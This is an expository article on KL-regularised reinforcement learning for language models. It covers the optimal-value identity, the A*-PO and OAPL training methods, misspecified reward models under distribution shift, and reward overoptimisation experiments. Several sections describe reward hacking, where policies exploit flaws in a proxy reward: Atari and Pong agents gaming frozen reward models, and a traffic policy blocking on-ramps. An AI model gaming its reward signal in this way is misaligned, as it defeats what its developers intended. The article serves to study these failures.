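Fix one prompt, and write $J(\pi)$ for the penalised score of a policy and $Z$ for an average over the reference policy's answers:

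$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\right].$$

The policy behind log-ratio rewards is $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, which rearranges to $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. If we put this into $J(\pi)$, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

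$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its score is $V^*=\beta\ln Z$. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, call this the Gibbs variational identity and use it at every step of a multi-step task.

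The policy in training appears only in the last term, which measures how far it falls short of the optimum. Drift therefore changes the shortfall but not $V^*$. $V^*$ changes if the developer changes the reward, $\beta$ or the reference policy, so it must be estimated again after a reference reset. If the reward comes from a flawed reward model, $V^*$ is the best attainable score on that flawed model.

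The formula also requires the policy to control everything that happens. Zhaolin Gao (2025), a co-author of Brantley's, states this condition as deterministic transitions in a blog post about their paper. Text generation meets it, since each new token is added to the text so far. Suppose a fair coin flip sets the reward to 0 or 1 whatever the policy does. The best possible average score is 0.5, but the formula with $\beta=0.5$ gives 0.72, because it treats the outcome of the flip as something the policy could choose.

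For a right-or-wrong reward, only the reference policy's pass rate $p$ matters:

$$V^*=\beta\ln\left(1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\right).$$

With $p=0.25$ and $\beta=0.5$, $V^*$ is about 0.48. The best policy succeeds 71% of the time, and its penalty for departing from the reference policy is 0.23. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty almost vanishes and $V^*$ is about 0.999.

| Reference pass rate | $V^*$ at $\beta=0.5$ | $V^*$ at $\beta=0.001$ |
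|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.000 |

At the smaller $\beta$, the value mostly separates problems that the reference policy sometimes solves from those it never solves, and hardly distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one.

### How A*-PO uses it

Brantley and colleagues built a training method, A*-PO, on this identity. Before training, the reference policy writes $N=8$ answers to every training prompt, a program marks them, and the trainer stores

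$$\widehat V^*(x)=\beta\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)\right).$$

This stage needs no gradients, so it can run in parallel on software built for fast text generation. Training then repeats a short cycle. The current policy writes one fresh answer per prompt, the program marks it, and the trainer takes gradient steps to reduce

$$\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\widehat V^*(x)\big)\right)^2 .$$

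The loss compares how much more likely the policy has made an answer with how far the answer's reward exceeds the stored value. Suppose two of the eight reference answers were correct and $\beta=0.5$, so the stored value is 0.48. A correct answer then has a target of 0.52, so it should become 2.8 times as likely as under the reference policy. A wrong answer should become 0.39 times as likely. These are the ratios for $\pi^*$, so if the stored value is exact, the loss is zero at $\pi^*$ on every answer, whichever policy generated it.

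Other methods spend more computation on the value of the *current* policy. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, and GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each one with the group's average. Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO with both, and with REBEL, a regression method that uses pairs of answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 competition maths problems. These are the 7-billion results, with accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 such problems:

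| Method | MATH500 (%) | Training hours | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The hours for A*-PO include the first stage. The evidence for its speed is better than for its accuracy. Its three-point lead over GRPO is a difference of 15 problems, reported without error bars, and at the smaller sizes the two methods scored about the same (57.8 against 58.0, and 66.2 against 66.0). GRPO also ran with only two answers per prompt, which makes its group average a very noisy baseline. In a test with much longer answers, A*-PO took 49 hours and averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems, while GRPO took 90 hours and averaged 21.0%.

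### The stored number belongs to a different objective

In these experiments, Brantley and colleagues used $\beta=1/2$ to estimate the value because they wanted a smooth estimate, and $\beta=0.001$ to train because they wanted a weak penalty. For a problem with a 25% pass rate, the trainer therefore stores 0.48, while the optimal value of the objective it trains on is 0.999, and more samples can't remove this difference.

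Because of this mismatch, the argument that the loss is zero at the best policy no longer holds. With the right value and $\beta=0.001$, a correct answer should become four times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This is also the largest average increase possible, because correct answers already have a quarter of the probability under that policy. If 0.48 is used as the value instead, the target ratio is about $e^{523}$, which no policy can reach.

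Training works anyway, and the gradient shows why. When the current policy has just written the answers, the average gradient of the loss is

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-r(x,y)+\widehat V^*(x)\right)\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The stored value is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it acts as a baseline and cancels out of the average. What remains is a constant times the ordinary policy gradient of the penalised objective at $\beta=0.001$. Brantley and colleagues prove this cancellation for a simple class of policies as a step towards a convergence result, but it holds for any differentiable policy.

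So 0.48, 0.999 or a stale value would all give the same average update in that first step. The A*-PO results are good evidence that one precomputed number per prompt can replace a value network or a group of fresh answers, but much weaker evidence that the number has to be an optimal value.

As the estimating $\beta$ goes to infinity, $\widehat V^*$ becomes the reference policy's mean reward, which goes stale. In one ablation, Brantley and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from infinity to 1/8, and both the training reward and MATH500 accuracy rose. In another, they raised $N$ from 1 to 32, and accuracy levelled off at about $N = 8$. So the choice of stored number matters in practice. This could be due to noise, since a better baseline gives steadier updates. But off-policy updates could also contribute, because the trainer split each batch of 256 answers in half and updated on each half, so the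 second update used answers from a policy one step old. The ablations don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Reused answers change what the number does

When the answers come from an older policy, the stored value no longer cancels out, so it affects the update. The same happens when a trainer takes several steps on one batch, though the effect is smaller while the policy has barely changed.

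Suppose the reference policy has a 25% pass rate on a problem, $\beta=0.5$, and the trainer fits the policy only to the reference policy's old answers. The loss is lowest at the correct pass rate of 71% if the trainer stores $V^*=0.48$, but at about 60% if it stores the mean reward of 0.25. With fresh answers and one update per batch, either value would lead to 71%.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) analyze the general case in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*. On old samples, a stored value below $V^*$ makes the target policy more cautious than $\pi^*$. A value above $V^*$ makes the target more aggressive and very sensitive to small errors, and the policy can collapse onto a few answers. They also show that the usual estimate from a small group tends to be too aggressive when the group includes the answer being scored.

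This helps to explain how *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* could train on very old samples. Its method, OAPL, applies the A*-PO loss to answers from a lagging copy of the policy, which is also the reference. Each time OAPL refreshes that copy, it discards the old answers and estimates the value again. It also uses two settings of $\beta$. The search for the maths runs covered 1 and 5 for the estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for training. At a 25% pass rate, estimating with $\beta$ at 1 or 5 gives a stored value of 0.36 or 0.27, close to the mean reward and far below the 0.999 that the training objective implies. OAPL stayed stable with lags of 50 and 100 updates on maths and about 400 on code. On code it matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a variant of GRPO, while using roughly 200,000 generated answers compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. *KARL* (2026) uses the same recipe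 to train agents that search for information, with the base model or an earlier checkpoint as the reference.

Sakhi and colleagues report that OAPL collapses, but they didn't run it the way its developers did. They used a single $\beta$ for both jobs, as the derivation prescribes. When they trained Qwen3-8B at a lag of 32 updates, OAPL became unstable if $\beta$ was small, and it also did badly at lags of 128 and 256. Their own version, which stores the group's mean reward minus $\beta$, remained stable across the same settings. So on old data, the stored values that have worked best are deliberately set below the exact optimal value.

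### Problems that the reference policy rarely solves

If the reference policy never solves a problem, $V^*$ and the pass rate of $\pi^*$ are both zero. This is because, as Hao and colleagues note, the optimal policy can produce exactly the outputs that the reference policy can. It can make a correct answer more likely only if the reference policy already has some chance of producing it.

A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the pass rate is rarely exactly zero, but it can be too low to measure. At a pass rate of 5%, eight sampled answers will all be wrong about 66% of the time, and the trainer will store a zero. Brantley and colleagues therefore assume in their performance guarantee that the pass rate is at least some $v_{\text{ref}}>0$ on every prompt. When $\beta$ is small, the part of their bound that comes from estimating $V^*$ grows with the square root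 of $1/v_{\text{ref}}$ and shrinks only with the fourth root of $N$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

They also tried dropping every prompt on which all the reference answers failed. With $N=8$, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy in that comparison. The saving is sensible, but it reintroduces a kind of staleness, because the filter depends on eight attempts by the reference policy and a removed prompt doesn't come back when the trained policy becomes able to solve it. The OAPL results suggest that this could matter in longer runs. Training raised the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts for every $k$ up to 256, so a model can fail a problem many times before training and still learn to solve it. When the current policy also fails every time, outcome rewards give it nothing to learn from, and step-level rewards are one attempt to provide a signal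 in such cases.

Small samples also make the estimate too low on average because the logarithm is concave. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. At a 25% pass rate with $\beta=0.5$, eight samples give an average estimate of 0.44 when the true value is 0.48. With $\beta=0.001$, the estimate is at least 0.998 if any of the eight answers is correct and 0 if none is, which happens 10% of the time. This is a good practical reason for using the larger $\beta$ in the first stage.

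Using more samples than that may not help much. The method in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains a model towards a filtered version of the base model, which requires a similar average over the base model's answers. Computing this average in advance from 128 answers showed no clear advantage over computing it during training from 4.

### Errors in the values of partial answers

The identity also holds partway through an answer, if the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing it. These partial values don't go stale either, and knowing them exactly would make training unnecessary. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use exact values to sample answers that follow $\pi^*$ exactly. At each step, the sampler multiplies the reference policy's probability for each option by $\exp(V^*/\beta)$, where $V^*$ is the value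 after taking that option, and draws an option with probability proportional to this product.

Nobody can compute these values exactly for long texts, so developers train a network to predict them, and small errors can add up. In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy writes a random string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string counts as correct if it has no *c*. The right distribution makes *a* and *b* equally likely. If the network overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 10%, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the right one is then about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. Every string is still correct, so a success rate wouldn't reveal that the mix of answers is wrong.

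The reward does fall in a second example, where the reference policy writes random zeros and ones and the reward is the share of ones. The best policy under the penalty writes a one 73% of the time. If the network's values lag one step behind, both options always get the same score, so the sampler writes a one 50% of the time and gains nothing over the reference policy.

Hao and colleagues prove that a simple method for learning values from a fixed set of old episodes finds a near-optimal policy, but the number of episodes in their guarantee grows exponentially with roughly the square of the task's length, divided by $\beta$. Lowering the value estimates wherever data are scarce removes the exponential factor. The guarantee gives an upper limit on the number of episodes needed, so the simple method may need far fewer in practice.

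Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the sampler backtrack. At each point it can add a step or delete the last one, with a probability that depends on the estimated value of the text so far. In the example with the lagging values, a poor choice shows up one step later, when the sampler can still undo it. If the estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth and the final reward is exact, the finished answers converge to $\pi^*$, although the computation grows with about the cube of the answer's length. They tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that wrote test cases for Python functions. Backtracking brought the lengths of the test cases closer to the right distribution (an error of 69.8 instead of 92.2) but made no clear difference to the types of data in them.

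Errors don't build up in this way if the approximate values are the exact values for some other reward. Values computed from a ratio of two language models' probabilities automatically have this property, but a separate network fitted to the reference policy's completions generally doesn't, even when its average error is small.

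## Why a reward model fitted to old outputs fails on new ones

Any value that a developer computes from a reward model, including $V^*$, is only as accurate as that model. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's answers can fail on later ones because it is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, or because its training comparisons include too few answers like those the trained policy now produces.

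### Why more labels may not help

Suppose that people judge answers only by length, and that the true reward of an answer of $\ell$ hundred words is $(6\ell-\ell^2)/3$, which rises until 300 words and then falls. The reward model is linear, $r=w\ell$. If the reference policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words, the longer one is better by one point, so people prefer it 73% of the time. A slope of $w=1$ predicts this rate exactly, and more comparisons between answers of these lengths won't reveal the error.

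Training then lengthens the policy's answers to 400 or 500 words. People prefer the shorter of these 73% of the time, but the reward model still predicts the opposite. Its Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance. The best linear reward for the new answers has a slope of −1 and a loss of 0.58.

Statisticians call this *covariate shift under misspecification*. The inputs change, the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and the model class doesn't contain that relation. Ackermann and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward parameters with the lowest expected loss on the reference policy's answers, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's answers. Unlimited labels on the reference policy's answers lead to $\theta^\circ$, and by definition

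$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the loss on the current policy's answers. The two sides are sure to be equal only while the current policy is still the reference policy. After that, the updates generally follow the wrong reward, and the run may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training. The argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly.

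Reweighting the old comparisons towards the current policy would make $\theta^*$ the target of the fit instead. Ackermann and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee the best policy either. In the length example, a slope of −1 is right for answers of 400 to 500 words, but training on it would then push answers below 300 words, where that slope is wrong.

### When the reward model can represent the truth

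A reward model with a squared term, $r=a\ell+b\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words, can represent the true reward ($a=2$, $b=-1/3$). Comparisons of 100-word with 200-word answers determine only the gap between those two scores, $a+3b=1$, and the straight line $a=1$, $b=0$ also satisfies this equation. If the reference policy sometimes writes 300 words, comparisons with 200-word answers also give $a+5b=1/3$. The two equations together determine $a$ and $b$, so the model gives the right score at every length, including lengths that no one has labelled.

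With a finite number of labels, the rarest kind of comparison limits how reliable the prediction is. Suppose there are 5,000 comparisons of the first kind and 50 of the second. The predicted gap between 400 and 500 words is three times the second measured gap minus twice the first, which magnifies the measurement errors in both. The true gap is −1 and the standard error of the prediction is 0.86, so about one fitted model in eight would still score the longer answer higher. With 5,000 comparisons of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.11.

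Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove the general result. If the model class contains the truth, plain maximum likelihood on the old data, which is the usual way to fit a reward model, has the best possible worst-case error on new data, up to a constant factor. Apart from a logarithmic term, the error shrinks in proportion to

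$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ (the Fisher information) measure how precisely the old and new inputs determine each parameter. The error is large when scores on the new inputs depend on parameters that the old inputs barely constrain. If the class doesn't contain the truth, plain maximum likelihood stops being optimal, and in certain worst cases the reweighted version is optimal instead.

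It is unclear whether the model classes used for real reward models contain people's true reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume they don't, while Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are flexible enough to come close. But Ge and colleagues' theorem also requires the number of labels to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. A reward model with billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand comparisons is unlikely to meet it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes a lack of systematic studies of over-parameterised models that don't contain the truth.

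Even a correct model class can give bad results when the policy maximizes the estimated reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, so the model class contains it. The paper constructs a four-action problem in which a greedy policy, which takes the highest-scoring action, loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. In the same problem, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a *pessimistic* policy, which judges each option by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

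*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a good guarantee for using the estimates greedily, without pessimism, if the data contain enough of the relevant answers, a condition called coverage. The guarantees for greedy and pessimistic policies are compatible because they require different kinds of coverage. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the bound for a greedy policy depends on how well the data cover all policies, while the bound for a pessimistic policy uses a weaker coverage condition. But pessimism is harder to apply because the developer has to know the coverage of every candidate policy.

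### How a small error becomes a large loss

RLHF moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, whereas in ordinary covariate shift the new inputs are unrelated to the model's mistakes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift under a KL penalty as an exponential tilt, the same $\exp(r/\beta)$ weighting that defines $\pi^*$, but applied to the *estimated* reward. With $\beta=0.1$, if the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the tilt weights that answer 148 times as heavily as an equally good one scored correctly.

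Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. Their measure of drift is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1 .$$

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy writes only answers the reference policy could have written, and that this divergence is finite. If the prompts also stay the same, the error in the policy's average reward is at most

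$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the reference policy's answers}} .$$

Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of bad answer once in every 1,000 outputs. The true reward of this answer is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The model's other scores are all correct and below 1. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is then only 0.001.

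| Share of bad answers | KL from reference | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (reference policy) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is exact in the last row, so no smaller multiplier would be valid in general. A developer can't calculate the bound in practice, because the squared error depends on the true reward, which preference labels don't provide. Sampling more answers during training doesn't reduce the reward error.

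*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses *regret*, the gap between a policy's true reward and the best policy's. As Ackermann and colleagues summarise the result, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret under distribution shift. In the last row of the table, for example, the reward model is exact on 99.9% of the reference policy's answers, but the resulting policy earns a true reward of 0. The result doesn't mean that every training run will end with a large regret.

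### A correlation that holds only under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A *proxy*, the reward that the developer optimises, is *r-correlated* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but optimising speed produces cars that block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits.

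The reward model with one bad answer in 1,000 also fits the definition. If the true rewards of the other answers average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between proxy and true rewards under the reference policy is 0.99. A policy that fully optimises the proxy produces only the bad answer and gets a true reward of 0.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Write $\Delta$ for a policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's, $\tilde\Delta$ for the same difference in the proxy, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. If the policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits with some probability, then

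$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between what the two policies visit. For the policy that always writes the bad answer, the bound is −2.51 standard deviations and the true change is −2.49.

The theorem gives a reason to subtract a penalty of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy. In the example, the bad policy then scores 0.004 and the reference policy 0.50, so the penalty removes the incentive to move to the bad policy. A KL penalty grows much more slowly as the bad answer becomes rarer under the reference policy. If the answer's reference probability were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the KL divergence of always writing it would double from 6.9 to 13.8, but the chi-squared divergence would rise from 999 to about a million.

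If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved, but there may be no policy that makes it positive. Setting the penalty also requires the correlation $r$, which depends on the unknown true reward. If a developer estimated $r$ by having experts score 500 of the reference policy's answers, there would be a 61% chance that the sample contained no bad answers. The correlation would then look perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

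For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the states a policy reaches as well as in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in the policy's choices, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on the choices alone can give a general lower bound like this one. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but it could matter for agents that use tools over many turns.

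The experiments support the point about states more strongly than the case for chi-squared over KL. These are the true rewards at whichever penalty strength worked best, a choice that a developer without the true reward couldn't make:

| Policy | Glucose task (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
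| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and choices | −47.6 | – |

In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, whose standard deviation was 0.27.

### When a KL penalty can't limit the damage

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a policy can gain unlimited estimated reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small. This holds when the estimated reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$.

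For example, suppose the probability of an error above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^3$. A new policy behaves like the reference policy except that one answer in 10,000 has an error above a million. These answers add about 150 points to the average estimated reward, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

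If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy can't raise its average much, because the KL divergence is tiny, and in the limit the policy is no better than the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in standard RLHF. It proves that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the estimated reward and the divergence. A chi-squared penalty would rule out this particular policy, whose chi-squared divergence is about ten billion.

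They also prove that the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence matters a great deal. In one of their examples without it, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact for unusually good or bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, and selecting for those scores yields an average true reward of zero.

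In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences but found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in reward. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, so there may be extreme errors elsewhere.

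A developer can prevent the unlimited version of the problem by bounding the reward, at the risk of ignoring genuinely extreme outcomes, such as large trading losses. Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. For example, the bad answer that occurs one time in 1,000 never scores above 1, but optimisation still takes the true reward to zero. Experiments have also measured overoptimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models' errors are not independent of the true reward.

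### When the labels come from another policy

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two gaps. One is between the initial policy and the data, and it exists from the start if another model wrote the labelled answers. The other develops between the trained policy and the data. They connect these gaps with two kinds of failure, which they call Type I and Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a bad answer that is rare in the data looks good by chance, and training makes it more common. In Type II, a good answer that is rare in the data looks bad by chance, and training removes it from a policy that was already giving it.

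These chance errors are common because preference labels are noisy. If the data contain only one comparison of an answer, a single wrong label is enough to make the answer's estimated reward wrong.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen in problems with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1. In their Type I example, the best answer makes up more than half of the data, and the best available policy has a bounded KL divergence from the initial one. The trained policy still has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one. In the Type II example, the initial policy is already the best available, and training has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. Both results apply to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and to several of its variants.

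One of those variants, χPO, includes a chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the initial policy generated the labelled answers, which is not true in these examples. Staying close to the initial policy protects against errors in rare answers only if that policy and the data favour the same answers.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it can matter which model wrote the labelled answers. They trained reward models for a Pythia-2.8B policy and used a larger reward model as the ground truth. A reward model trained only on other models' answers correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs written by those models, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the initial policy. The gap is partly because the policy's answers are harder to rank. Even a reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked only 66.0% of those pairs correctly,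 so about 7 of the 17.5 points seem to come from training on other models' answers.

### An accurate reward model can be a poor training signal

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give the policy little to learn from. Razin and colleagues explain this with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that a given policy writes to a prompt:

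$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right].$$

The gradient used to train a policy depends on both the reward model and the policy. If the policy produces only answers that the reward model scores almost equally, the gradient is close to zero, even if the small differences in score rank the answers perfectly.

With exact gradients and very small learning steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or estimated, by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

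As the policy changes, the variance of its rewards can fall even if every score stays as accurate as before. For a right-or-wrong reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. Low variance is harmless if the policy has nearly mastered the task, but it is a problem if the policy's answers all have similar estimated quality and much better ones are still possible.

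The best reward model can also differ between policies that are equally good. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never writes the second learns quickly from the first reward model. The second reward model gives nearly all of that policy's answers the same score, so learning from it can take arbitrarily long. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer.

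Experiments by Razin and colleagues with ordinary language models are consistent with this. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six models, one of them an artificial case built by shrinking the score differences of the ground truth without changing its rankings. In a test with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but it didn't produce the largest gains in true reward because the model was inaccurate.

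## Experiments that optimise a frozen reward model against a known true reward

The theory explains why a frozen reward model can fail as the policy drifts, but not how soon a real one will fail or how far the true reward will fall. To measure this, researchers need the true reward of new answers at every stage of training, and asking people for it would cost too much.

The usual substitute for human judgement is a *gold reward*, a trusted scorer that is often a large reward model. It labels pairs of answers, and researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then freeze the proxy and optimise a policy against it. They don't use the gold score to train the policy, but they record both scores as the policy drifts so they can see when the gold score starts to fall.

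*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern that later studies follow. The paper notes that the design's main limitation is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but misses any gap between the labels and what people want. One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 generated answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (gold score 0.48). Of 1,000, it was an answer describing a tornado (−0.34), and of 30,000, one describing a pothole (0.55). The gold model gave the tornado a low score but scored the pothole higher than the correct answer.

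### Frozen reward models in games

Early experiments used games and simulated robots, where the built-in score is the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the start. Those agents did poorly, even though the labels came from the built-in score. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that an agent reaches different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to its early play captures only part of the true reward.

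Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent and a reward model together on each of nine Atari games, with 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model kept changing, although a finished reward model should make the game easier to learn. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted this result in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as an example of an agent gaming its reward model.

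The labels in this experiment covered one agent's whole training run, so the reward model was trained on more than a beginner's play. The new agent presumably found exploits that the first had never tried, or that new labels had corrected only in the states the first agent visited. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued labelling, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose.

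Both studies also compared labels from the built-in score with labels from people. In the Atari experiments, human labels gave clearly worse results on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The labellers had tried to encourage promising play, which distorted the reward, and in Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score ignores. However, Christiano and colleagues got better results from human labels on a simulated four-legged robot, where they had asked the labellers to favour clips of the robot standing upright. Human labels have systematic patterns that a clean scorer's labels lack, so the size of an effect in a gold-reward experiment may not be the same when people provide the labels.

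### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models. Their gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, always preferring the answer with the higher score, and the researchers kept 10,000 of these pairs as a test set. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gold scores were normalised so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

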